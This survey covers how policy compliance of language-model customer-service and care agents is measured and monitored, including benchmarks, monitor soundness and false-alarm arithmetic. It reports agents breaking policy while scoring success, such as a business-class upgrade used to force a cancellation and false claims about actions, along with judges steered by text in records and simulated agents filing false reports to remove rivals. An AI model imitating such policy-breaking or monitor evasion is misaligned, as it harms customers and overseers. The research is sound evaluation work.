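A guard can stop the airline agent from cancelling an ineligible ticket, but it cannot ensure that the agent transfers a customer who needs a human colleague or describes a fare rule correctly. To check these things, testers have to compare what the agent did with the policy. Agents built on language models seldom follow a long policy every time, so testers usually report compliance as a rate. The rate depends on whether they count single actions, whole runs or an agent's record over many runs.

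### Permitted, forbidden or neither

Gelfond and Lobo's Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL) defines compliance exactly for single actions. An AOPL policy contains statements such as "permitted(e) if cond" and "obl(h) if cond", where e is an action, h is an action or its omission, and cond is a condition on the situation. A statement can be strict or hold only "normally", and the policy can rank the "normally" statements. Meyer and Inclezan (2021) restate the definitions in *APJA*, with each action falling into one of three grades of compliance.

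| Grade | What follows from the policy | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly compliant | the action is permitted | cancelling an unflown business-class ticket after the customer says yes |
| Weakly compliant | neither that it is permitted nor that it is forbidden | cancelling a ticket and booking a new one because the agent may not change the old one |
| Non-compliant | the action is forbidden | changing the flight on a basic economy ticket |

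Compliance with obligations has no intermediate grade. An agent complies if it does everything it must do and nothing it must not do, and otherwise it fails to comply.

If a permission is only the absence of a prohibition, as in the standard logic of norms, strong and weak compliance are the same. The distinction matters when a policy has gaps. A hospital might require strong compliance from a robot that handles medicines, so that it does only what the policy's writers foresaw, but accept weak compliance in the robot's small talk. A high share of actions that are only weakly compliant also suggests that the policy needs more work, however good the agent is.

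The terms vary between papers. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) includes strong compliance within weak compliance and calls the middle grade "underspecified". It also defines a set of simultaneous actions as non-compliant if the policy forbids every one of them, whereas Meyer and Inclezan require only one forbidden action. If the care robot makes a forbidden call while giving a permitted lunch reminder, the combination is neither compliant nor non-compliant under Glaze and Inclezan's definition. Meyer and Inclezan's definition is better, because a permitted action should not excuse a forbidden one.

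### From single actions to whole runs

AOPL defines compliance for each action in the situation in which it occurs. Meyer and Inclezan point out that it does not define compliance with obligations for a whole run or rank runs by compliance. It also does not specify what happens when the policy permits an action that the agent must refrain from. Meyer and Inclezan treat this conflict as a contradiction in the policy if both rules are strict. In their approach, the prohibition overrides the permission if the permission holds only "normally".

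They adopt the rule that a run never regains compliance once it loses it. One weakly compliant action makes the rest of a plan weakly compliant at best, and one forbidden action makes it non-compliant. However, their agent disregards breaches that happened before planning, so an agent that had to break a rule can start "turning a new leaf". This suits an agent deciding what to do next, but an auditor who did the same would never find a violation. Glaze and Inclezan instead judge each past action by the settings in force when it happened, which is also a fair way to audit an agent whose policy has changed.

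Grading a run by its worst action can still miss a violation. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. One of its four types of violation concerns cumulative sums. Suppose an agent may give a customer at most $100 in goodwill payments without approval, and it makes three payments of $60. A check on each payment's size alone passes all three, although they total $180. Compliance therefore has to be defined on the whole run, as membership of the set P, and not only on its steps.

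### Late, repaired and partial compliance

An obligation in AOPL applies at the moment its condition holds, so a literal translation of rule R2 would require the care robot to call emergency support the instant the smoke alarm sounds. To give the robot its two minutes, the policy's writers have to add a clock and make the obligation apply when the two minutes end. Before that deadline, a run without a call is neither compliant nor in breach, so if a recording stops 90 seconds after the alarm, the only correct verdict is "pending". A test that cuts conversations off after a fixed number of turns needs a rule for counting such cases.

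If the robot calls after three minutes, it has broken R2, but the late call is far better than none. If R2 had an "otherwise" clause with a fallback for missed deadlines, a robot that carried out the fallback would still comply with the rule as a whole. Without such a clause, the robot has still broken R2, and the late call affects only how serious the breach is. The same goes for an airline agent that cancels the wrong booking and restores it a minute later.

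*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check recorded runs against them. For rules about the order of steps, AgentPex scores runs using severity tiers, which depend on whether a forbidden step succeeded, was attempted and then corrected, or was caught beforehand.

A simpler measure of degree is the share of actions in a plan that are strongly compliant, which Glaze and Inclezan use to choose between plans. As a measure of conduct it has an obvious weakness. One forbidden cancellation among ten actions gives 90 per cent compliance, and ten harmless look-ups would raise that to 95 per cent. AgentPex limits this kind of dilution by taking the lower of two numbers, a weighted average of all its scores and the lowest score on any critical check:

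*S* = min(lowest critical score, weighted average).

If the average is 85 but a critical check scores 40, the run gets 40.

Violation counts over many runs can be misleading if they include the same omission repeatedly. *PROBE* reports that most of its checks apply to particular events, such as a tool call or a price quotation, but some can record a violation at every turn in which the agent omits something. An agent that omits one required statement throughout a long conversation then appears much worse than one that makes a single forbidden booking. *PROBE* corrects for this by removing repeated violations of the same policy.

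### Correct outcomes without the correct procedure

τ²-Bench scores only the final database and the facts that the agent has told the customer. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses this score for an airline agent, and although a language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, that judgement has a weight of zero. An agent can therefore break the policy and receive full marks.

He and colleagues, who built SOTERIA, give an example with GPT-5.4-mini. A customer asked to cancel two reservations, and the agent cancelled both without checking whether anyone had already flown. It also upgraded one of them to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround that He and colleagues consider contrary to the policy. The benchmark scored the run as a complete success because cancellation was the expected result.

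*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents get the right result without looking up the facts it depends on. In one example, a customer says she booked this morning and wants to cancel. The agent cancels without opening the reservation to check. If she is telling the truth, the 24-hour rule allows the cancellation, and nobody notices that the agent skipped the check.

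For every change an agent made to the database, the method replays the guard code that ToolGuard generates for the corresponding tool. Whenever the guard needs to look something up, the method searches the earlier part of the run for the same look-up or another that would have provided the same information. If it finds none and the final result is correct, it counts a near miss. The tests ran six models four times each on the 50 airline tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark.

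| Model | Runs that changed the database (of 200) | Near misses among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% |

GPT-5-chat's near-miss rate is only 8.5 per cent across all 200 runs, but an agent that changes nothing cannot have a near miss, so the higher figure is more informative. Qwen's low rate is also misleading, because Qwen attempted changes far more often than the others, including forbidden ones, and had the highest overall failure rate.

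Agents most often skipped checking whether a new flight was available, a check that used a tool Rabinovich and colleagues had added to the benchmark. The results also depend on the detector, which is code that a language model wrote to search each run for near misses. Claude Sonnet 4's code agreed exactly with one researcher's labels on about 400 runs. GPT-5.1-Codex's code reported near misses in 17 and 20 per cent of two agents' runs, whereas the researcher found them in 7 per cent of each agent's runs.

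Whether a near miss breaks the policy depends on the wording. If the customer did book within 24 hours, an agent that cancels without checking complies with "Cancel only if the customer booked within 24 hours" but violates "Check that the customer booked within 24 hours." Either way, a near miss suggests that the agent may break the policy in other runs, because it would probably also have cancelled for a customer who lied. Mistral-Large-3 made this kind of mistake in Cao's audit when it accepted a customer's false claim to be a gold member.

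### Corrupt success

Successful runs can hide faults other than near misses. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a run a "corrupt success" if the benchmark counts it as successful but it fails at least one of six further checks. To pass them all, the agent must not break the policy, misstate it, misreport data, claim an action it did not take, disregard the customer's stated wishes or leave a direct question unanswered. They multiply the benchmark's score by the result of each check, 0 or 1, so a single failure makes the run's score 0. GPT-5 judged the runs.

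| Model | Domain | Success | Success with all six checks passed | Runs with no policy-breaking action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 77% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | shop | 79% | 58% | 91% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | shop | 61% | 27% | 73% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | shop | 68% | 16% | 50% |

Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes were corrupt. The extra checks also changed the ranking. In the shop, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi, but Kimi had more successes without a fault.

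Policy-breaking actions made up 35 per cent of the faults in the airline's corrupt successes for GPT-5, 30 per cent for Kimi and 24 per cent for Mistral. Many of the other faults were false statements about the policy or the customer's data, which an airline should still take seriously, as the Air Canada case shows. A company that wants to know how often its agent makes forbidden changes needs a separate figure, because the figures above, of up to 78 per cent of successes, also include these other faults.

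Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tests and agreed with GPT-5 on about 94 to 95 per cent of them. Since they read only runs that GPT-5 had flagged, their check does not show how many faulty runs GPT-5 passed, including runs of its own. They also found accidental successes, for example when the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out.

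The severity of violations matters as much as their frequency. Sharma and colleagues found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had a perfect score. By far the most common was sending the customer text in the same message as a tool call, which the airline's instructions forbid but which harms nobody directly. In one run, AgentPex also deducted points because the agent told a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". It reported another fault because the agent did not look up two cancelled reservations again afterwards, a step that came from a plan AgentPex had predicted for the task. OpenAI's o4-mini never mixed text and tool calls, but in seven instances it changed something in an account without verifying the customer's identity. Counting all violations equally would therefore favour o4-mini, although it was the more dangerous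 agent.

### Results for agents without a guard

Most published results are success rates, which are a poor substitute for compliance rates because some successful runs break the policy and many failed runs do not. Rabinovich and colleagues estimate that policy violations account for only about a quarter of failures in the airline tests. In the table above, GPT-5 avoided forbidden actions in 84 per cent of airline runs but succeeded in 60 per cent.

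Newer models have not done much better on the airline tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports 61.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 at its default reasoning setting, and *PolicyGuide* reports 64 per cent for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Pro reached 77 per cent on the corrected tasks that Rabinovich and colleagues used, so faulty tasks may explain part of the shortfall in the other results. Tools often report no error when an agent fails. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, 78 per cent of a cheaper model's failures left the database in a wrong state without a tool error.

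*LEANGUARD* (2026) measures violations more directly. A language model judge found a tool call that broke the policy in 9.7 per cent of τ²-Bench runs without a guard. The rate was about 15 per cent for the two smallest of the five models tested and between 5.1 and 7.6 per cent for the three larger ones. These rates are much lower than those for corrupt success, mainly because the judge checked only for forbidden calls, not what the agent said.

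In τ³-Bench, Sierra added harder settings, including one in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of internal documents. Sierra reported about 63 percentage points of room for improvement on the banking tasks, which implies a best success rate near 37 per cent. An apparently later ranking, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, puts Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5. On the 278 tasks in *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 with reasoning succeeded 85 per cent of the time in text, while voice agents succeeded 31 to 51 per cent of the time even with clean audio.

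JourneyBench scores how well an agent follows a prescribed procedure. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) generated its 703 test conversations from flow charts they drew up for an online shop, a loan office and a telephone company. If the agent's sequence of tool calls differs at all from the expected one, the conversation scores 0. Otherwise the score is the share of values, such as account numbers, that the agent entered correctly. When the models had the whole procedure in their instructions, GPT-4o averaged 0.56, GPT-4o-mini 0.44, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 both 0.25.

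This scoring penalises even a harmless extra look-up, so a low score does not always mean the agent did something wrong. The models were at least about a year old when the paper appeared in January 2026, and the researchers work for Observe.AI, which sells customer-service software. The scores are more useful for comparing ways of giving an agent its rules than for estimating what current models can do.

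### Repeated attempts

The airline benchmark reports consistency as pass^*k*, the probability that all of *k* attempts at the same task succeed. An agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of single attempts has a 0.9⁸ = 0.43 chance of succeeding eight times in a row, if the attempts are independent. For a task with *n* recorded attempts, of which *c* succeeded, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts. The benchmark averages this estimate over tasks. Pass^*k* is easy to confuse with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which rises as *k* increases while pass^*k* falls.

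Real agents are more consistent than independence would imply. *PolicyGuide* gives both figures for GPT-5.4 without a guard.

| Domain | Single attempts | Four in a row, if independent | Four in a row, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64% | 17% | 46% |
| Shop | 80% | 41% | 60% |
| Telephone company | 38% | 2% | 19% |

The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. In the airline tests, GPT-5.4 succeeded on all four attempts at 23 of the 50 tasks, but on only a third of its attempts at the others. A model that always succeeded on 90 per cent of tasks and never on the rest would have a pass^8 of 90 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for a model that had a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt at every task.

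An airline still has reason to consider the lower number, because its next eight customers will have different problems. If their requests arrive at random from the same mix of tasks, the chance that all eight conversations succeed is 43 per cent, whether failures are scattered or concentrated in a tenth of the tasks. The pass^*k* metric adds information about how to fix the agent, since failures that recur on the same tasks point to particular rules or tools. Scattered failures give engineers less information about what to fix.

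Agents appear more erratic when the standard is stricter. By the benchmark's own score, GPT-5 completed 44 per cent of airline tasks successfully in all four attempts, 26 per cent in none, and 30 per cent in some but not all. With the six checks of Cao and colleagues, the share of tasks with mixed results rises to 50 per cent, and the share on which GPT-5 was faultless in all four attempts is only 18 per cent.

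### Developers' behaviour documents

The documents that developers publish to describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, are also policies. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from such documents. Language models generated prompts to test each statement and judged the responses. The study found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent.

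Its central test uses the developer's own model to judge whether the developer's models follow the developer's document, a standard they should at least meet. Failing is a bad sign, because the developer cannot blame an outsider's reading of its text. Passing is weaker evidence, since the model that answers and the model that judges may share a misreading. Any laboratory that grades its own models with its own judge has the same problem, and it also decides which prompts to include.

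Independent judges can disagree about whether a response complies. In Zhang and colleagues' study of the Model Spec, the failure rate was about five times as high when one judge's objection was enough to fail a response as when a majority had to object. A compliance rate for such a document therefore means little unless readers know who judged the responses and how disagreements were settled. The study also used requests that put values in conflict, so its failure rates do not estimate how often the models break the Model Spec in ordinary use.

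### Many rules at once

Suppose a policy has 200 rules and an agent follows each of them in 99.5 per cent of runs. If its failures are independent, it follows all 200 in about 37 per cent of runs (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To follow them all in 95 per cent of runs, it would need to follow each one in about 99.97 per cent of runs.

The calculation depends on how one counts rules. Kang and colleagues divide the airline's 167-line policy into 43 requirements. From the airline agent's instructions, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its steps, with some overlap. If the agent complies with each rule 99.5 per cent of the time, the formula predicts full compliance in 81 per cent of runs with 43 rules and 59 per cent with 104, for the same task.

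GPT-5's measured rate of 84 per cent for actions in the airline tests is close to the first prediction, but partly by luck. Most conversations involve only a few of the rules. For example, a customer who wants to cancel a ticket never triggers the rules on baggage. If ten rules apply in a typical run, an agent that follows each one about 98.3 per cent of the time would follow all ten in about 84 per cent of runs.

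Failures are also rarely independent. An agent that never opens a reservation may break the rules on dates, cabins and flown flights all at once. Sharma and colleagues note that a single invented value can cause a run to fail three of their checks. When failures cluster, more runs are free of violations than the formula predicts. If an agent breaks each of 200 rules in 0.5 per cent of runs, the share of clean runs can be anywhere from zero, when every violation falls in a different run (200 × 0.5 per cent = 100 per cent), to 99.5 per cent, when all the violations fall in the same runs.

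Averages can also hide a single rule that is often broken. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the rule against combining text with a tool call in 128 of 140 runs. If it had followed 199 other rules in every run, its average compliance per rule would still have been 99.5 per cent, but only 9 per cent of its runs would have had no violations. In such a case, it makes more sense to fix that rule, or drop it if it serves no purpose, than to look for a generally more obedient model.

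A long list of rules might also make each rule harder to follow. JourneyBench offers some evidence for this. Balaji and colleagues tested the same models in two setups. In the first, the agent received the whole procedure at once. In the second, it saw one step at a time, with only that step's tools, and ordinary software chose the next step. GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.56 in the first setup to 0.72 in the second, and GPT-4o-mini scored higher in the second setup than GPT-4o did in the first.

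The improvement came from cases where a tool failed or the customer left out required information. When a tool failed, GPT-4o scored 0.51 with the full procedure and 0.86 with one step at a time. When the customer left out required information, it scored 0.31 and 0.53. When the customer supplied everything and every tool worked, it scored 0.87 both ways. Some of the improvement probably came from the software that chose the next step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a shorter list. It does suggest that GPT-4o could follow a long procedure until something went wrong, and then tended to continue without the missing information or the result of the failed call.

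## Compliance in deployment: detecting violations and explaining incidents

Requests from the airline's real customers do not come with an answer key, as benchmark tasks do. The airline has only a record of the conversation, the tool calls and whatever else its systems logged. A monitor reads such records and reports violations. Unlike a guard, it cannot prevent violations, but it can also check what the agent says and what it fails to do.

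### What the record has to contain

How much a monitor can establish depends on which runs its record can tell apart. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, make this exact. For a run *r*, they write *m*(*r*) for the set of runs that might have happened, given what the monitor observed. With a perfect record, *m*(*r*) contains only *r*. With no record at all, it contains every possible run. The monitor then has three possible verdicts:

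- violation, if every run in *m*(*r*) breaks the policy;
- compliance, if every run in *m*(*r*) respects it;
- undecided, if *m*(*r*) contains runs of both kinds.

The care robot's rule R2 requires an emergency call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but the robot's log might omit the seconds from every timestamp.

| Alarm logged at | Call logged at | Actual delay | Verdict on R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
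| 14:05 | 14:06 | under 2 minutes | compliance |
| 14:05 | 14:07 | between 1 and 3 minutes | undecided |
| 14:05 | 14:08 | between 2 and 4 minutes | violation |

This monitor never raises a false alarm. The actual run is always in *m*(*r*), so if every run in the set breaks the rule, the actual run does too. Bulling and colleagues call such a monitor sound. They label a false alarm a "false negative", the opposite of normal usage. The monitor is not complete, because it misses some violations, such as a call made after two and a half minutes when the log records a gap of two.

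Soundness also requires an accurate record. If the telephone system's clock runs three minutes fast, *m*(*r*) may not contain the actual run, and the monitor may report a violation that never happened. A monitor that relies on the robot's own log also misses events that the robot fails to detect. If the fall detector misses someone behind the sofa, the log contains no fall, so a monitor for R3 reports no violation.

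Some violations can be detected only by combining two logs. Suppose the airline promises every passenger on a cancelled flight either a refund or a certificate, but not both. The accounts department's log records refunds, and the agent's log records certificates. Each log leaves open whether a passenger received the other form of compensation, so neither is enough to detect a violation. Combining them leaves only the runs consistent with both, which is enough to determine whether the airline followed the rule. Bulling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same form. They also show that a single alert for passengers who received both would not be enough, because it would miss passengers who received neither.

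Engineers can check before deployment whether the planned logs are sufficient for a given rule. Bulling and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, as is ordinary model checking for the logic they use.

### A rule that no monitor can decide

The airline lets a customer cancel if her travel insurance covers her reason for cancelling. Suppose a customer with an insured economy ticket says she is ill. She may really be ill, or she may be well and have found a cheaper flight. Her words, the agent's tool calls and the final database are identical in both cases. If the rule concerns her actual reason, no monitor that reads only this record can decide whether the agent was entitled to cancel, however capable its model, because the record does not show whether she is ill.

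The airline can either collect more evidence, such as a doctor's note, or change the rule so that it depends on the reason the customer gives. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) study the second option in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*. In their example, a road has a limit of 60 miles per hour, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the speed camera can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70. The camera can establish that a car at 80 is speeding, but it can't distinguish a car at 60 from one at 70, so the verdict for both is "undefined".

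Their solution is to enforce the closest rule that the monitor can always decide, which here is a ban on speeds above 70. Drivers at 70 escape, but nobody who kept to 60 receives a fine. For rules with a trigger and a deadline, Alechina and colleagues prove how to construct the best replacement:

- For an obligation, count the trigger and the deadline only when they have certainly occurred, and count the required action as done whenever it may have been done.
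- For a prohibition, count the trigger and the forbidden action only when they have certainly occurred, and treat the prohibition as over once its deadline may have passed.

The best replacement never penalises a compliant agent, and no other replacement with that property misses fewer violations. Finding it can take exponential time.

This approach suits a monitor whose reports lead to fines. With a care robot, inspecting a log unnecessarily is unfair to no one, while a late call about a fire could kill someone. The robot's operators would do better to accept some false alarms and flag every run in which the delay may have exceeded two minutes.

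A weakened rule can also become the one that agents actually follow. Alechina and colleagues argue that agents which reason about norms need to know which norms are in force, but a driver who knows about the camera can drive at 70 without being caught. In another of their examples, a university requires lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software cannot easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that the message includes a grade and a minimum amount of text, a check that a lecturer or an agent could pass with filler.

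### Checking a thousand rules at once

Many rules in a prose policy concern meaning, so the monitor is usually a language model. Asking a large model about each rule separately becomes slow and expensive when there are many rules. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that MyCity, a chatbot run by New York City, was subject to more than 2,000 distinct rules.

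Their verifier is a language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It processes the conversation once, stores the result, and evaluates each rule against it independently, so adding or reordering rules does not change the verdicts on existing rules. For each rule, it gives probabilities for "yes" (satisfied), "no" (violated) and "not applicable". On a single H100 graphics processor, it checked 1,000 rules against a record of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in 1.81 seconds. A general-purpose model of the same size that also reused its stored result would have taken an estimated 6.8 seconds.

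Someone first has to turn each rule into questions that a human auditor could answer from the record alone. A question about compliance with all relevant financial regulations is too broad for this and has to be broken down into narrower ones, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" The table shows the verifier's accuracy after further training for each task, with GPT-5.4 for comparison.

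| Test | Verifier | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented conversations, regulations covered in training | 88.8% | 83.9% |
| Invented conversations in two new fields, health care and card payments | 77.7% | 75.5% |
| Real calls about insurance benefits | 86.5% | 74.6% asked one question at a time, 83.9% filling in one form |

The comparison on invented conversations gives the verifier an advantage, because its training examples showed when each regulation applies, while GPT-5.4 had to work this out from the question. On the real calls, an otherwise identical model without general training in rule-checking did equally well, at 87.0 per cent. Training for the particular task mattered much more, since without it the verifier scored slightly below the 47.5 per cent that a program would get by always answering "yes". An airline using such a monitor would therefore need labelled examples from its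 own field.

Pitis and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect when a conversation broke at least one rule, using DynaBench, a set of 543 conversations with about 14 rules each. They measured F1, which combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The verifier scored 0.885, and a larger model, Gemma 4 26B, scored 0.922. The score rose to 0.946 when the verifier picked the three rules most likely to have been broken and Gemma judged only those.

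Breaking the rules down into questions also lowered Gemma's score, from 0.922 with the original rules to 0.807 with all the questions. A model wrote these questions, and as with the guards' formulas, a monitor can judge a translated rule accurately and still misjudge the policy.

### "Does not apply" and "cannot tell"

The verifier returns "not applicable" in two different situations. For example, it may check whether a reply discloses that an AI wrote it. If one program is replying to another and no consumer is involved, the disclosure rule does not apply. If the log doesn't show whether the recipient was a person, the rule may apply, and nobody can tell whether the agent broke it. In the terms of Bulling and colleagues, the first case is compliant and the second is undecided.

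A compliance rate can be misleading if "not applicable" covers both conversations where the rule was irrelevant and those where the record was too poor to judge compliance. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 conversations against one rule and returns 990 "yes", 10 "no" and 9,000 "not applicable". If the rule was irrelevant in all 9,000, the agent complied in 99 per cent of the conversations where it applied. But if the rule applied in 1,000 of the 9,000 and the record was too poor to judge, the agent complied in between 990 and 1,990 of 2,000 conversations, or 49.5 to 99.5 per cent.

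Merging the two answers also means that if a fault deletes part of every log, some violations become "not applicable" and the agent's results appear to improve. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that an irrelevant rule can be ignored while an undecidable case may need to go to a person, and they suggest checking separately whether the rule's precondition holds. Their tests cannot show how well this would work, because none includes both situations. All 304 "not applicable" labels in the invented conversations and all 140 in the insurance calls mean that the rule did not apply, while all 903 in a set of contracts mean that the contract did not cover the question.

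People also find the boundary difficult. Three of the researchers labelled 75 items from the invented conversations as "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and each pair gave the same answer on only 65 to 73 per cent of items. Agreement rises to between 88 and 92 per cent if "no" and "not applicable" count as the same answer. The benchmark's label differed from the annotators' most common answer in 18 cases, and in 12 of these a person had chosen "not applicable" where the benchmark's label was "violated". The annotators had not been told when each regulation applies, and most of the disagreements disappeared once they had this information. A monitor's rules therefore need an explicit trigger, like the "when" in the care robot's rules.

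### Errors by model judges

The verifier was trained on 394,000 examples labelled by other models. Two models labelled each example, and a third determined the label when the first two differed. To check the labels, three of the researchers judged a sample without seeing the models' answers. The labels matched the human majority on 61 of the 69 items that could be scored (88.4 per cent), and on 95.8 per cent of the 48 items where all three researchers agreed. Labels from the single model that had generated most of the examples matched the majority on only 73.9 per cent of the 69 items.

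These figures describe the training labels, not the verifier's own verdicts. With a sample of only 69, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 94 per cent. Label quality still matters, because a model trained on mistakes repeats them. The researchers confirmed that the single model's label was wrong for nine items. A verifier trained on that model's labels repeated all nine mistakes, while one trained on the improved labels agreed with the human majority on seven of the nine.

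The verifier's most serious weakness was that, on real insurance calls, its trained versions marked 19 to 26 per cent of violations as satisfied. They were usually confident in these errors, so having a person review the 30 per cent of calls with the most uncertain verdicts would have raised the share of rule-breaking calls caught only from 84.7 to 87.4 per cent. Running several copies of the verifier would not have solved the problem either, because three separately trained copies all missed the same 4 of the 37 calls that contained a violation. Pitis and colleagues conclude that their verifier suits monitoring and escalation better than enforcement on its own.

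Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, also found that a cheap judge flagged too few violations in every setting. They used GPT-5-mini to decide which agents in a simulation had broken the rules, and it agreed with a more expensive judge, based on GPT-5.4, on 81 to 89 per cent of agents. Other judges flag too many cases. In the study of near misses among airline agents, one detector reported near misses more than twice as often as a researcher did.

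When Pitis and colleagues asked a small general-purpose model whether replies had followed certain instructions, it gave no usable verdict in 10 per cent of cases, often because it carried out the instruction instead of judging the reply. Text in a record can evidently steer the model judging it, and a dishonest customer or agent might exploit this. The researchers did not test their verifier against agents trained to deceive it.

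### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of an airline's conversations contain a violation, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 2 per cent of the clean ones. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 that contain violations and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about 68 per cent of its flags would be false alarms.

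| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No violation | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms are real, or about one in three. In general, if a share *p* of runs contains a violation, the monitor catches a share *c* of them, and it flags a share *f* of clean runs, then the share of alarms that are real is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

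The less often an agent breaks the rules, the more likely an alarm is to be false. With the same monitor, 84 per cent of alarms would be correct if one conversation in ten contained a violation, but less than 5 per cent would be if only one in a thousand did. Of the 50 insurance calls, 37 broke at least one rule, so missed violations are the main problem there and false alarms are a minor one.

The formula also shows that when violations are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real more than catching more violations does. If 1 per cent of conversations contain a violation, raising the catch rate from 95 to 100 per cent barely changes that share. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the airline would have to cut false alarms from 2 per cent of clean conversations to about 0.1 per cent.

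Long policies make false alarms harder to avoid. If a monitor checks 1,000 rules and wrongly reports a violation of each rule in 0.1 per cent of conversations, independently of the others, then about 63 per cent of clean conversations will trigger at least one false alarm. To keep that figure at 2 per cent, each rule's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.002 per cent. Checking 1,000 rules in two seconds is therefore of limited use unless the verdict on each rule is extremely accurate.

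A second judge could review every alarm. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 real alarms and only 4 of the 198 false ones, so 96 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real. But two language models often misread the same sentence in the same way, so the real gain would be smaller. A person with access to more records, such as the insurance terms, is more likely to make different errors.

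An airline should not report its monitor's alarm rate as its violation rate. In this example, the monitor flags 2.93 per cent of conversations, although only 1 per cent contain a violation. If the airline knows the share of violations the monitor catches, *c*, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, it can recover the violation rate by subtracting *f* from the alarm rate and dividing by *c* − *f*. The result is sensitive to small errors in *f*. If the airline took *f* to be 2.5 per cent when it was really 2, it would estimate that fewer than 0.5 per cent of conversations contained a violation.

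### Agents that report one another

An airline can read its own agent's logs but not those of a travel agency whose software books its seats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish settings in which one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. As deployments move from a single organisation to the open internet, the deploying organisation loses control, and some failures arise between agents, where no single organisation can control them. Letting agents report one another is one way to detect violations across organisations.

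Ye and Steinhardt tested this in three simulations, each lasting 15 rounds. Agents marketed products on social media, competed to give the chatbot reply that users preferred, or fished in a shared lake. Each simulation had written rules, for example against deceptive product claims, and any agent could report another. Half the agents were meant to be bad. In some trials, the bad agents had extra training on harmful material unrelated to the simulations, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. In others, they were told to win at all costs, and sometimes also encouraged to misuse the reports.

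At first, any report removed its target immediately. The agents trained on harmful material broke the rules more often than the good agents. In the marketing and chatbot simulations they also filed many more false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to. Good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because a competitor who takes too many fish harms everyone else in the lake, which gives the others a reason to report real offenders. Agents told to win by any means filed false reports there too, and the simulation collapsed within three rounds.

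Ye and Steinhardt then tried several ways of handling reports. The scores below, for the agents trained on harmful material, measure how well each method removes rule-breakers without removing compliant agents. Removing agents at random would score 1.

| What follows a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accused agent is out at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
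| As above, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reports count according to the reporter's reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing agents whose reports the checker rejects seems fair, but it did worse than chance in the chatbot simulation. Good agents sometimes make mistakes and so does the checker, so honest reporters were removed as well. A reputation tolerates the occasional error. An agent with *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports has the reputation

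(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

which starts at 2/3. When the combined reputations of the agents reporting a target reach 2/3, the small model checks the accusation. However, an agent can protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. After ten of each, it still has 12/23, or 0.52.

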